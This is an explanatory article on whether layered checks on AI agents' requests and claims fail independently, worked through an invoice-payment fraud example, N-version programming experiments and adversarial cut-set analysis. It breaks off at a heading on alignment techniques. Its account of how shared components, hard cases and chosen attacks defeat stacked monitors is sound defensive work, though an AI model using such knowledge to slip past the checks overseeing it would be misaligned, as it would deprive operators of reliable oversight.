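# Independence Assumptions in the Layered Verification of AI Agents' Requests and Claims

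## What layered verification is and what it assumes

Layered verification means putting the same request or statement from an AI agent through several checks, and usually acting on it only if it passes them all. The general idea, called defence in depth, is much older than AI. Operators of nuclear plants, for example, add surveillance and emergency plans in case a reactor stops running normally. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe defence in depth as having several protections so that safety survives the failure of some of them. They connect it with the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up.

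Security advice for AI agents follows the same pattern. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), for example, recommends "multiple independent controls at different layers". The advice depends on the word "independent", which can mean several things.

### Agents, requests and claims

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as making payments, sending messages or changing code, with limited supervision. The EU's AI Act does not define the term, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out, but EU bodies describe agents similarly, as systems that carry out sequences of actions with little human involvement in the intermediate steps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents on the market, includes only systems that can make consequential decisions without continuous user input.

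How much an agent does alone depends partly on its settings. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a platform for scientific computing, distinguishes three levels. At "assist", the agent proposes changes and the user makes them. At "approve", the agent makes changes itself, but stops for the user's confirmation before it submits any computing job or changes anything outside the user's own project folders. At "autopilot", it does not stop. When the agent stops at the "approve" level, it makes a request, which is a proposal to do something that needs permission. Changes to the agent's own configuration files always need approval, because an agent that could edit them freely might alter its own permissions.

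A claim is a statement of fact that an agent offers as a reason for trust, such as "the tests passed" or "the manager approved this". Claims can be wrong without anyone noticing. In *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, Zhang (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how many accounts had a connection to a certain account during March. The database holds 343 but returns them a page at a time, and the first page has 100 rows. An agent that answers "100" has run a valid query and produced a plausible but wrong number. Zhang breaks even this short claim into several assertions that can fail separately: that the query matched what the user meant, that it ran correctly, that the result was complete, and that the stated number follows from the result. A program can check some of these, but no program inside the database can establish the first, because the user's meaning is not stored there.

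A verification channel is one route for checking a request or claim. It includes the information source, the device used for the check, and the person or program that judges the result. Layered verification uses several channels to check the same request or claim.

### A supplier changes its bank account

Companies already give agents the job of paying suppliers' invoices. The agent described in Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* watches a mailbox for invoices, extracts the amounts, matches each invoice to a known supplier and drafts the purchase record. It cannot post an invoice by itself, and a person must approve the steps that Microsoft classes as high-risk, such as creating a new supplier. The agent also shows its reasoning to the person who reviews the draft. Microsoft notes that a company can have its staff check invoices for fraud before the agent receives them.

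Nacha (2019), which governs a large US network for bank payments, describes vendor impersonation fraud, in which an organisation receives a message that appears to come from a real contractor and asks it to update the contractor's payment details. The next payment then goes to the fraudster. This overlaps with business e-mail compromise, a wider category in which criminals often use a genuine e-mail account that they have taken over. The FBI's internet crime complaint centre (IC3) lists losses of $3 billion from business e-mail compromise in 2025, second only to investment fraud.

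Suppose an accounts-payable agent has somewhat wider powers than Microsoft's. It receives an e-mail in a long-standing supplier's name, with an invoice attached, saying that the supplier has changed banks. The agent requests that the supplier's bank details on file be replaced and the invoice paid to the new account. It supports this request with the claim that "the supplier has confirmed the new account." The company allows the change and the payment only if three checks pass.

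1. The supplier's e-mail: a message from the address on file must ask for the change.
2. A second AI model reads the same e-mail and judges whether it is genuine.
3. A manager gets an approval prompt on a phone, reads the agent's summary of the request, and approves or refuses.

### The arithmetic of layering

Suppose that each check misses 5% of frauds, so that on its own it would let 1 in 20 through. If the checks are independent, the second misses 5% of the frauds that got past the first, and the third misses 5% of what is left. Together they miss

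0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

of all frauds, which is 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000. That is 400 times better than any of the three alone, and no single check had to be very good. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of checks on agents' actions, calls this reasoning the multiplication argument. In Yang's version, a set of fixed rules misses 13.4% of the actions that it should block and an AI model misses 10.5%, so the two together should miss about 1.4%. (How close real pairs of checks came to the prediction depended heavily on which two Yang paired.)

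Layered verification depends on the checks being independent. Dung and Mai compare one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten poor ones that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail on the same occasions, they all fail together 10% of the time, and the single good safeguard is the better choice.

Without independence, the individual miss rates guarantee only that a stack that requires every check to pass will miss no more than its best check. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for guardrails on generative AI, gives this weaker bound alongside the product of the miss rates and calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact". In the payment example the weaker bound is 5%, so three checks with the same individual miss rates could together let through 1 fraud in 8,000 or 1 in 20, and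 testing each check separately would not show which.

Multiplying the layers' miss rates can give the wrong result for ordinary reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a model with an input filter and an output filter. If neither filter can handle a language, both miss the same harmful text in that language, so multiplying miss rates from English tests does not give the combined miss rate for a deployment in India. The book still defends the multiplication as a starting point, because the calculation shows which attacks face only one control and which face none.

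Yang points out that stacking checks also stops more honest payments, because a single false alarm can stop one, even though a fraud must get past every check. If each of the three checks independently stops 2% of honest requests, the company wrongly stops nearly 6% of them. Suppliers complain, which gives the company a reason to build a way around the checks.

### "All must pass" and "any one will do"

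Multiplying the checks' miss rates gives the overall miss rate only if a request or claim must pass every check, so a way around some of them can invalidate the calculation. If passing any one check is enough, a fraudster who can try all three needs to fool only one. Three independent checks that each miss 5% would then let through 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of frauds.

Few companies would choose that rule for payments, but they arrive at it by adding fallbacks for people who lose phones, forget passwords or go on holiday. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) represents the ways into an online account as a graph. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) is a login or approval that requires two or more kinds of proof: something the user knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). In the graph, MFA is an "and", while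 a recovery route, such as a reset link, is an "or". An "and" gets the security score of its strongest branch, because an intruder has to get through every branch. An "or" gets the score of its weakest, because getting through any one branch is enough. This method gives less credit for a second factor than multiplication would, because two factors together score only as high as the stronger one alone.

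In the payment example, suppose that the company adds a rule for emergencies: if a payment is urgent and nobody can reach the manager, a help desk may release it after a phone call. Suppose too that the help desk misses 5% of frauds, independently of the other checks. A fraudster who can try both routes now gets through with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000125) × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.0501,

or about 1 time in 20. The three original checks work exactly as well as before, and they hardly matter.

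A fallback needs its own layers to avoid this. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards institute's rules for online identity, treat account recovery this way. For an account at the middle of the three assurance levels, the user must present two recovery codes obtained by different methods, present one code plus a proof still registered to the account, or repeat the identity checks. The provider must also notify the account holder of every recovery, so that the real owner has some chance of noticing a false one.

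### Out-of-band channels

FBI IC3 gives the standard advice on changed bank details, which is to verify the change with the intended recipient through a secondary channel. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* advises calling a number that the company already knows and trusts, never one that appears in the message. A number in the message may connect the caller to the forger.

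A call of this kind uses an out-of-band channel, which is a communication path separate from the one on which the request arrived. NIST gives a more specific definition for logins, where the out-of-band device is something the user holds, usually a phone, that can communicate with the service over a path separate from the login session. In a familiar version, the service sends a short code to the phone, and the user types it into the website.

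NIST allows the two paths to end on the same device, as long as the device does not leak information from one to the other without the user taking part. It does not allow e-mail, because someone may need only a password to open it, and because others can intercept or reroute it on the way. NIST has also stopped accepting prompts that displayed the same code on both channels and asked the user to compare the two and approve. Users approved without comparing, and some approved to end a stream of unwanted prompts. The user must now carry the code from one channel to the other, which binds the confirmation to the exact session it approves so that it cannot be used for another.

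The manager's prompt in the payment example looks out-of-band in the ordinary sense, because the supplier's message came by e-mail and the prompt arrives on a phone. The prompt gives the company a second way to reach the manager, but not necessarily a second way to check the facts about the supplier's bank account.

### Three senses of independence

All three checks depend on the same e-mail. The first consists of the e-mail, the second model reads it, and the manager reads a summary by an agent that has also read it. How independent the checks are also depends on whether the agent and the second model come from the same developer, whether the manager can open the company's mailbox on the phone that shows the prompt, and whether anything on the manager's screen would reveal that the agent had misunderstood the e-mail. These are different kinds of question, and people who call checks "independent"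 may have any of three properties in mind.

Checks are statistically independent when the probability that they all give the wrong answer on the same case (joint failure) equals the product of their separate failure probabilities. The figure of 1 in 8,000 is correct only if the checks are independent in this sense.

Checks are independent against an adversary when defeating one does not reduce the effort needed to defeat the next. Average miss rates are a poor guide to this kind of independence because a fraudster chooses which case to present. Yang states that the study's figures describe particular collections of actions, with nobody adapting to the checks, and that an attacker who knows the fixed rules can write an action that none of them matches.

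Two channels lack independence of components when they have a shared dependency, which is a device, account, record, person, supplier or model on which both rely. European payment law addresses this in *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, which requires payment firms to ensure that a breach of one element of a customer's proof of identity does not compromise the reliability of the others. If an element runs through a multi-purpose device, the firm must also limit the damage a compromised device could do, for instance by keeping the software in separate secure environments.

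Checks can have one of these properties and lack another. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, starts from IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying software, which calls for the organisation doing the checking to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Ghanem argues that two organisations can meet all three conditions but license the same AI model and share its blind spots, so their errors are not independent.

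*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a design for business software that does better in this respect. In addition to an AI judge, the design uses ordinary program code to compare extracted values with the source document and to test whether an invoice's line items add up to its total. These checks can catch a figure that a model has invented, even when the AI judge accepts it. They would do little against a carefully forged invoice, because its line items can still add up to its total.

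## Statistical independence and how it fails

When two checks are statistically independent, knowing that one missed a fraud gives no information about whether the other missed it. If one misses a share p of frauds and the other misses a share q, a share pq gets past both. For example, if each check misses 5% of frauds, 0.25% get past both, or 1 in 400.

### Correlated failures

Checks that tend to miss the same frauds have correlated failures. The correlation coefficient, written ρ (rho), is 0 when the failures are independent and 1 when both checks miss exactly the same frauds. Including it gives the general formula for joint failure:

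P(both miss) = pq + ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The term pq is the product rule, and the rest corrects for correlation. If each check misses 5% of frauds, the formula reduces to 0.0025 + 0.0475ρ. At ρ = 0.3, joint failure is about 1.7%, nearly seven times the product rule's 0.25%. Once the first check has missed a fraud, the second misses it about a third of the time, compared with 1 time in 20 if the checks were independent.

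The correction matters so much because the product of two small miss rates is tiny, and even a modest correlation adds more than the product itself. Negative correlation can help far less than positive correlation can hurt. If two checks each miss 5% of frauds and are independent, both miss the same fraud 0.25% of the time. If they never missed the same fraud, their correlation would be only about −0.05, and the joint miss rate would fall by 0.25 percentage points. Perfect correlation would raise it by 4.75 points.

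A low ρ can also mislead when the miss rates differ. Suppose one check misses 5% of frauds and a better one misses 1%. If the weaker check misses every fraud that the better one misses, it adds nothing, yet ρ is only about 0.44. The joint miss rate is a safer measure.

### Hard cases

Failures can be correlated because the checks share a part, such as the e-mail that all three payment checks rely on. Checks that share nothing can still fail together, because some cases are harder than others.

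Eckhardt and Lee turned this idea into a mathematical model in 1985, and *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains it in a review of the field. The model describes N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and a system runs all the versions and compares their outputs. Each possible input x has a difficulty θ(x), which is the probability that a program fails on x when it is picked at random from all those the teams might have written.

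Eckhardt and Lee make a generous assumption about the teams. They suppose that the teams work so separately that, on any particular input, one program's failure says nothing about another's. Two programs then both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². The overall rate of joint failure is the average of θ(x)² across all the inputs that the system meets, and an average of squares is larger than the square of the average unless all the values are the same. The difference is the variance, which measures how much difficulty varies from input to input:

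P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

Checks on payments work the same way. Suppose that 90% of frauds are crude and each check misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are sophisticated and each check misses 41% of those. Each check's overall miss rate is still

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05,

but both checks miss

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 0.0169

of all frauds. That is 1.69% instead of 0.25%, and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, even though the checks have no component in common.

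The product rule goes wrong here because it assumes that the second check misses 5% of whatever gets past the first. Frauds that get past the first check are not typical frauds. Sophisticated ones are only 10% of the total but 82% of those that the first check misses, so the second check mostly sees hard cases. Adding a third check of the same quality brings the joint miss rate down to 0.69%, or about 1 fraud in 145, which is a long way from 1 in 8,000. (These averages assume a fixed mix of frauds. An adversary who can pick the hard case faces a 41% miss rate at every check.)

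The gap can be much wider when failures are rare. Littlewood and colleagues construct an example in which no program ever fails on 99% of the inputs, and a few difficult inputs make up the rest. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, and a randomly chosen pair fails together 0.37% of the time. The product rule would give 0.0034%, about 110 times too low. The second program helps somewhat, but it fails in most of the cases where the first one does.

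The model is more useful as an explanation than for calculating numbers. Measuring the difficulty of a single input requires running many separately written programs on it, and real projects rarely have more than two or three. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot assume any particular level of dependence and have to measure it.

### Forced diversity

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the teams differ only by chance, so every team finds the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that have to work in different ways, for instance with different programming languages or testing methods. This is forced diversity. Each method, A or B, now has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

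P(both fail) = (average difficulty for A) × (average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties.

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. It is negative if they tend to be easy for B, and A and B then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

To see how much better, keep the miss rates of 1% and 41% from the payment example, but let each check have a different hard tenth of the frauds. On 80% of frauds both checks miss 1%, and on the other 20% one misses 41% and the other 1%. Together they miss

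0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.41 × 0.01 = 0.0009,

or 0.09% of all frauds, although each check still misses 5% on its own.

Calling the supplier on a number the company already knows might bring some of this benefit, because who answers the supplier's phone has little to do with how convincing the e-mail is. Having a second AI model read the same e-mail is less promising, since a message that is hard for one reader to judge is probably hard for another.

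Nobody should count on doing better than independence would predict, though. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. When Littlewood and Miller looked for one in experimental data, they found a positive correlation in one data set and a negative one in another, and the negative case was somewhat contrived. A weaker result is easier to rely on. If two methods are equally reliable on average, using both is better on average than using one of them twice, even if many of the same inputs are hard for both.

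The condition about equal reliability matters. Suppose we replace one of the two original payment checks with a very different one that misses 40% of both crude and sophisticated frauds. Its failures are independent of the other check's, but together the two miss 0.4 × 0.05, or 2%, of frauds. The original pair missed 1.69%, even though its failures were correlated.

### Common causes and the beta factor

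Reliability engineers often use a simpler model, in which some failures have a common cause that disables every component at once and the rest are independent. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. Safety engineers usually estimate it with a structured checklist. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the same model to AI systems that audit other AI systems and share parts with them, such as the underlying model or tools.

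If β is 0.1 and each check misses 5% of frauds, a common cause accounts for a tenth of those misses, so every check fails on the same 0.5% of frauds. Each check also independently misses about 4.5% of the remaining frauds, and two checks both miss about 0.2% of them, so together they miss about 0.7% of all frauds. A third check lowers this to 0.51%, but adding more checks of the same kind can't bring it below 0.5%.

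The table compares this with independence and with the example of crude and sophisticated frauds. Every check in it misses 5% on its own.

| Number of checks | Independent | 10% of frauds are hard | Common cause, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.69% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.69% | 0.51% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.28% | 0.50% |

With two checks, the hard cases cause more joint failures than the common cause does. With four, the common cause is responsible for more, because each added check has some chance of succeeding on a hard case but no chance against a cause that defeats every check. A company therefore cannot extrapolate to four checks just from measuring how two perform together, because it also needs to know why the two failed together.

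Getting below the floor requires a check that the common cause does not affect. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that adding one such check can reduce misses more than adding an unlimited number that share the cause. In the payment example, one ordinary check and one independent check with the same 5% miss rate would together miss 0.25%, half of what an unlimited number of similar checks would miss. They add that this is the best case. Removing shared components does not remove all the correlation, because two reviewers with no component in common can still miss the same difficult inputs.

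### Twenty-seven programs and one million tests

All of this would matter less if separately made checks failed independently in practice, as early advocates of N-version programming more or less expected. If they were right, engineers could combine several ordinary programs into a very reliable system, and perhaps spend less on testing each one.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported the first experiment designed to test the assumption statistically. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version of the same program for a simple anti-missile system. The program read simulated radar data, evaluated 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to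 discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment, and each got a different set so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the reference program's. Six programs never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed 9,656 times.

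Two or more programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 127 inputs. The observed number was roughly 100 standard deviations above that, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

If the programs had failed independently, three or more would have been expected to fail together on fewer than one of the million inputs. They did so on 704, including two on which eight programs failed.

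The students' common mistakes came from the problem itself. Several students checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle between them. They remembered that the points are in line if the angle is zero but forgot that this is also true at 180 degrees. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is fine in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. A shared teacher does not fully explain the mistakes, because in the preliminary analysis all the common faults involved programs from both universities. According to Knight and Leveson, the specification was not to blame either, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities and they had corrected them.

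This fits Eckhardt and Lee's account of hard cases quite well. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem were difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar.

### The critics and the reply

The experiment annoyed some proponents of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped develop the method, and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson went through their objections in 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

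The critics' main complaint was that the students had worked too casually. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They cited their own experiment with six programs, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. They also said that the problem was too small and that 200 acceptance tests were too few.

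Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence. A system that compares outputs is vulnerable when two programs fail on the same input, and in their experiment programs often did so because of different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. The critics had not published the failure rates needed for a comparison. As for quality, the students' programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, against 27% in one of the UCLA experiments (though the test inputs there may have been unusually difficult). Knight and Leveson also noted that the critics' 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

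The strongest part of the reply is a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly. The group analysed 20 programs from four universities, where the programmers had used a development method close to the one the critics favoured, and it also rejected independence.

The objection about size is harder to dismiss. Both sides had used small programs written by students. But Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence did not hold for the problem in their experiment, not that N-version programming was useless, and they said that other experiments would have to show how far the result extends.

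Experiments may never be able to show that very reliable programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they really fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often. Engineers could test them for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure. They might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

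Payment checks fail more often than aircraft software, so strong correlation between their failures is easier to detect. If two checks each miss 5% of frauds and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, a trial with 300 frauds should produce about five joint misses, compared with fewer than one on average under independence. But confirming with 99% confidence that three checks jointly miss no more than 1 fraud in 8,000 would take about 37,000 frauds in a row without a joint miss, by the standard calculation that Littlewood and colleagues use.

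### The same experiment with AI coding agents

AI coding agents make separate versions of a program cheap to produce, which has revived interest in the question. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification. They used five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages in 69 combinations, each of which produced one program. As in the original experiment, a program had to pass 200 tests to be included, and 48 did.

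On one million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115.36 expected under independence. This ratio of 3.7 is lower than the students' ratio of 10, but it understates how similar the programs were, because an input counts the same whether two programs failed on it or twenty. In 121 of the 210 pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs, a correlation of 1. In most of these pairs, the two programs came from different agent systems.

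Geometry again caused errors. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form a triangle with an angle of more than 90 degrees. The mistake appeared in programs by several agents in all three languages. Changing the language did not help much, presumably because the error was in the mathematics, not the code.

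It is not clear how much of this comes from hard cases and how much from common causes. The agents' models probably learned from overlapping text, which Ron and colleagues list as a possible confounder. The students had not learned from the internet and still made correlated geometric mistakes, so shared training data is unlikely to explain all of the correlation. Ron and colleagues also used only one specification and ran each combination once, and a repeat would probably give somewhat different counts.

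### How much redundancy still helps

Redundancy can still help when failures are not independent. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and let each group decide by majority vote. On average, a single program failed on 387.44 of the million inputs, and a group failed on 130.99. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group failed on 419.

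Knight and Leveson's programs improved more. The table shows average failures per million inputs in both experiments. The last column is calculated from the individual programs' failure rates, assuming that they failed independently.

| Programs | Single program | Voting group of three | Group of three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 by students | about 700 | about 40 | about 1 |
| 48 by AI agents | 387 | 131 | about 0.3 |

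So redundancy can help even when failures aren't independent, but by much less than the product rule predicts. In both experiments, voting removed most failures, but dozens or hundreds of times as many remained as would have under independence.

Much of the agents' improvement also came from outvoting one bad program. The worst of the 48 programs caused more than half of all their failures. The other 47 averaged about 173, so the voting groups' 131 is a modest improvement. The students also had one program that caused about half of their failures, but the rest still averaged about 360, nine times the rate for their voting groups. Voting works well against a single bad program, but it cannot overrule a mistake that two of a group's three members share.

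Majority voting differs slightly from layered verification, because a voting group of three gives the wrong answer if two members do, whereas a fraud has to get past every payment check. An older system at Swedish State Railways is closer to the payment example. It ran two programs side by side to control signals and turned the lights red if the results differed, so it was unsafe only when both programs wrongly agreed that the track was clear. The drawback is more red lights. Correlated errors still make the dangerous failure more common, since two checks that can answer only "genuine" or "fraudulent" always agree when they are both wrong.

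A larger study suggests that the pattern extends beyond missile software. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve AI models, most of them small or fairly old, solve 224 programming problems in five languages. On average, 65.9% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain, and 71.78% did so on edge cases such as the largest allowed input. The test treats all inputs within each category as equally hard, so it cannot separate the effect of difficult inputs from that of similar models.

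Nogueira and colleagues also found that majority voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and voting among five achieved 44%. The share of problems solved correctly rose from 88% for single programs to 90% for groups of three and 91% for groups of five. Groups of programs by the same model achieved less than 30% of the potential improvement. Asking a model for unconventional solutions made almost no difference to which inputs it failed on, so using different models helped more than using different instructions.

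These are all averages over many possible groups, but a company has only one. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some of the voting groups in Knight and Leveson's experiment were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

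## Independence against an adversary who chooses

The figure of 1.69% for two checks assumed that one fraud in ten was a hard case. A fraudster who knows which frauds are hard has no reason to send any other kind. If every attempt is a hard case, each check misses 41% of attempts, and both miss

0.41 × 0.41 ≈ 0.168,

or about 17%, ten times as many. Three checks all miss about 7%, compared with 0.69% before. The checks are the same as they were. Their 5% miss rate described how they did on the old mix of frauds, and the fraudster has changed the mix.

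The mix can also change without an adversary. In two collections, the fixed rules that Yang tested missed about 6% of the actions they should have blocked, but they missed 53% in a third, which came from an area the rules did not target.

Allowing for correlation still underestimates this fraudster, who gets 17% through, because even perfect correlation would raise the joint miss rate only to 5%. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed set of seven defences for government chatbots, adjusts for correlation by moving the estimate from the product of the miss rates towards the miss rate of the worst layer. An adversary can exceed even the worst layer's miss rate if that rate is an average over easy and hard attacks.

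Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, recommend measuring checks separately for each type of attack. They discuss pairs of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for hostile activity. If two detectors fail independently within each type, their joint miss rate is the average of the products of their miss rates for each type, weighted by how common the type is. But Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that attackers control those weights. Against an adversary, the relevant figure is therefore the largest product for any one type.

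The table does this for the two pairs of payment checks from the previous section. Each check misses 5% of the original mix.

| Pair of checks | Original mix of frauds | Fraudster picks the best type |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak on the same tenth of frauds | 1.69% | 16.8% |
| Each weak on a different tenth | 0.09% | 0.41% |

When the two checks have different weaknesses, the pair is about 19 times better on the original mix and 41 times better against the fraudster. The result also depends less on assumptions, because for every type of fraud, one of the checks misses only 1%. The pair therefore can't miss more than 1% of any type, even if failures within a type are perfectly correlated. This limit holds only if the types are narrow, because a fraudster can also look for the hardest case within a type.

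### Minimal cut sets

A fraudster can also attack what the checks rely on, such as a mailbox. Engineers study this kind of problem with fault trees, which show how individual failures combine to cause an accident. A cut set is a set of failures that together are enough to cause the accident. *Finding minimal cut sets in combined event- and fault tree systems* (Vatn, 2011) calls a cut set minimal if removing any failure from it would make it insufficient. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry *Minimal Cut Set Approach* includes human failures in its definition, which is useful here because a manager performs one of the payment checks.

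The three payment checks have at least three minimal cut sets, each with only one member:

- **The supplier's mailbox.** A fraudster who controls it can send the request from the address on file, and the other two checks rely on that message.
- **The company's mail system.** Someone who can alter messages there doesn't need the supplier's mailbox.
- **The agent.** Suppose that the supplier really is changing banks, but the agent puts the wrong account number in both the request and the summary. The e-mail is genuine, and the manager has nothing to compare the number with.

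The first two assume that the message is convincing enough to fool readers who have no other information, so they make the fraud likely, not certain. The third doesn't need a fraudster, because an honest mistake by the agent has the same effect.

The emergency help desk adds a fourth set, since fooling the help desk is enough by itself. Suppose the company closes this route and instead requires an employee to call the supplier on a number the company already knows and read out the account number from the request. A fraudster who controls the supplier's mailbox now also has to control the supplier's phone line, for example through a SIM swap. The same is true of a fraudster who controls the mail system or the agent, so the three remaining sets each grow from one member to two.

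If the agent can edit the record that contains the supplier's phone number, however, control of the agent is again enough to commit the fraud. A dishonest bookkeeper at the supplier who both writes the e-mails and answers the phone could also commit it alone. The size of a cut set is only a rough guide to security, because a fraudster will look for the set that is easiest to compromise, and two badly protected accounts may be easier to take over than one well-protected account.

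### Listing what can fail together

Distributed computing has a similar problem when several servers keep copies of the same data and the system has to give correct answers even if an attacker controls some of them. Designers usually assume a limit on how many servers can be faulty at once.

In *Byzantine Quorum Systems*, Malkhi and Reiter (1997) replaced this number with a list of sets of servers, called a fail-prone system. The designer assumes that all the faulty servers will belong to one set on the list. Malkhi and Reiter wanted to answer the criticism that break-ins may not be independent. Servers in the same place, under the same administrators or with the same software may all be vulnerable to the same attacker.

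Take three of the payment checks: the second model, the manager and the phone call. If only one can fail at a time, the list is

{model}, {manager}, {call}

and any two checks include one that works. But the model and the manager both depend on the e-mail, so a more realistic list is

{model, manager}, {call}.

*Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (Cachin and Tackmann, 2019) defines a core set as a minimal group that always contains at least one working member. Here the core sets are {model, call} and {manager, call}. The model and the manager don't form one because they can fail at the same time.

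Assuming a maximum number of failures gives a worse answer whichever number the company picks. If it assumes at most one failure, it will accept the model and the manager as a safe pair. If it assumes at most two, it will think it needs all three checks, although the call and either of the others would be enough.

One working check is enough here because any check can refuse the payment. When servers must agree with one another, more than one must work. In many such systems, no three sets on the list may together include every server, which corresponds to requiring that fewer than a third of the servers be faulty.

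The list is still an assumption, and people can reasonably disagree about it, so Cachin and Tackmann let each participant keep its own. They noted in 2019 that nobody had used lists more complicated than a simple count in practice.

Splitting a set on the list requires real differences between its members. Obelheiro, Bessani and colleagues (*How Practical are Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems?*, 2006) consider independence a reasonable assumption for accidents but not for coordinated attacks, since an attack that works on one server works on all identical ones. They suggest varying the servers' software, location and administrators. Having different administrators makes it harder for an intruder to get into every server by deceiving people.

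### Does probability apply to attackers?

Cut sets and fail-prone systems don't use probabilities. Some security experts doubt that probabilities make sense for deliberate attacks, because attackers don't act at random and it is unclear what a probability would measure.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability here measures the defender's uncertainty. Their first premise is that defenders don't know when the next successful attack will come or what it will be, even though the attacker acts on purpose. They compare this to a software bug, which causes a failure every time the same conditions occur, although nobody knows when those conditions will occur next. Their second premise is that probability is the right way to reason about uncertainty. For a one-off event, it expresses how strongly someone believes the event will happen, not how often it happens.

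The first premise is hard to deny, but the second is harder to defend because attackers can react to what defenders believe. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an example in which experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defenders may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The attacker chooses the third, so the attacks the experts thought most likely have a probability of zero.

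Keeping the estimates secret doesn't fully solve this, since the attacker may learn something the defender doesn't know. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%. Either would kill a million people without defences. The defender can protect heavily against one, which would save 900,000 people if that attack succeeded, or partly against both, which would save 800,000 in either case.

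If the attacker prefers B but can find out in advance whether it will work, the defender should protect against A as well. There is a 40% chance that B won't work, and the attacker will then try A. Protecting only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting against both saves 576,000.

Ezell, who had defended the conventional method, objected that intelligence analysts do account for terrorists' knowledge. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't account for knowledge that only the terrorists have.

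This reply works against a single confident estimate of what an attacker will do, but it doesn't show that probability is useless. Brown and Cox use probabilities throughout their own examples. They recommend considering every set of probabilities that fits what the defender knows, then choosing the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Littlewood and Strigini say that predicting one-off attacks by hostile governments from past data is close to impossible. They value probability mainly for comparisons that hold over a wide range of numbers.

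So the two sides are closer than they first appear. In the payment example, the company doesn't know what share of future frauds will be hard cases, but it can still choose between the two pairs of checks by comparing their worst cases, which are 0.41% for the pair with different weaknesses and 17% for the other.

### Seven alignment techniques

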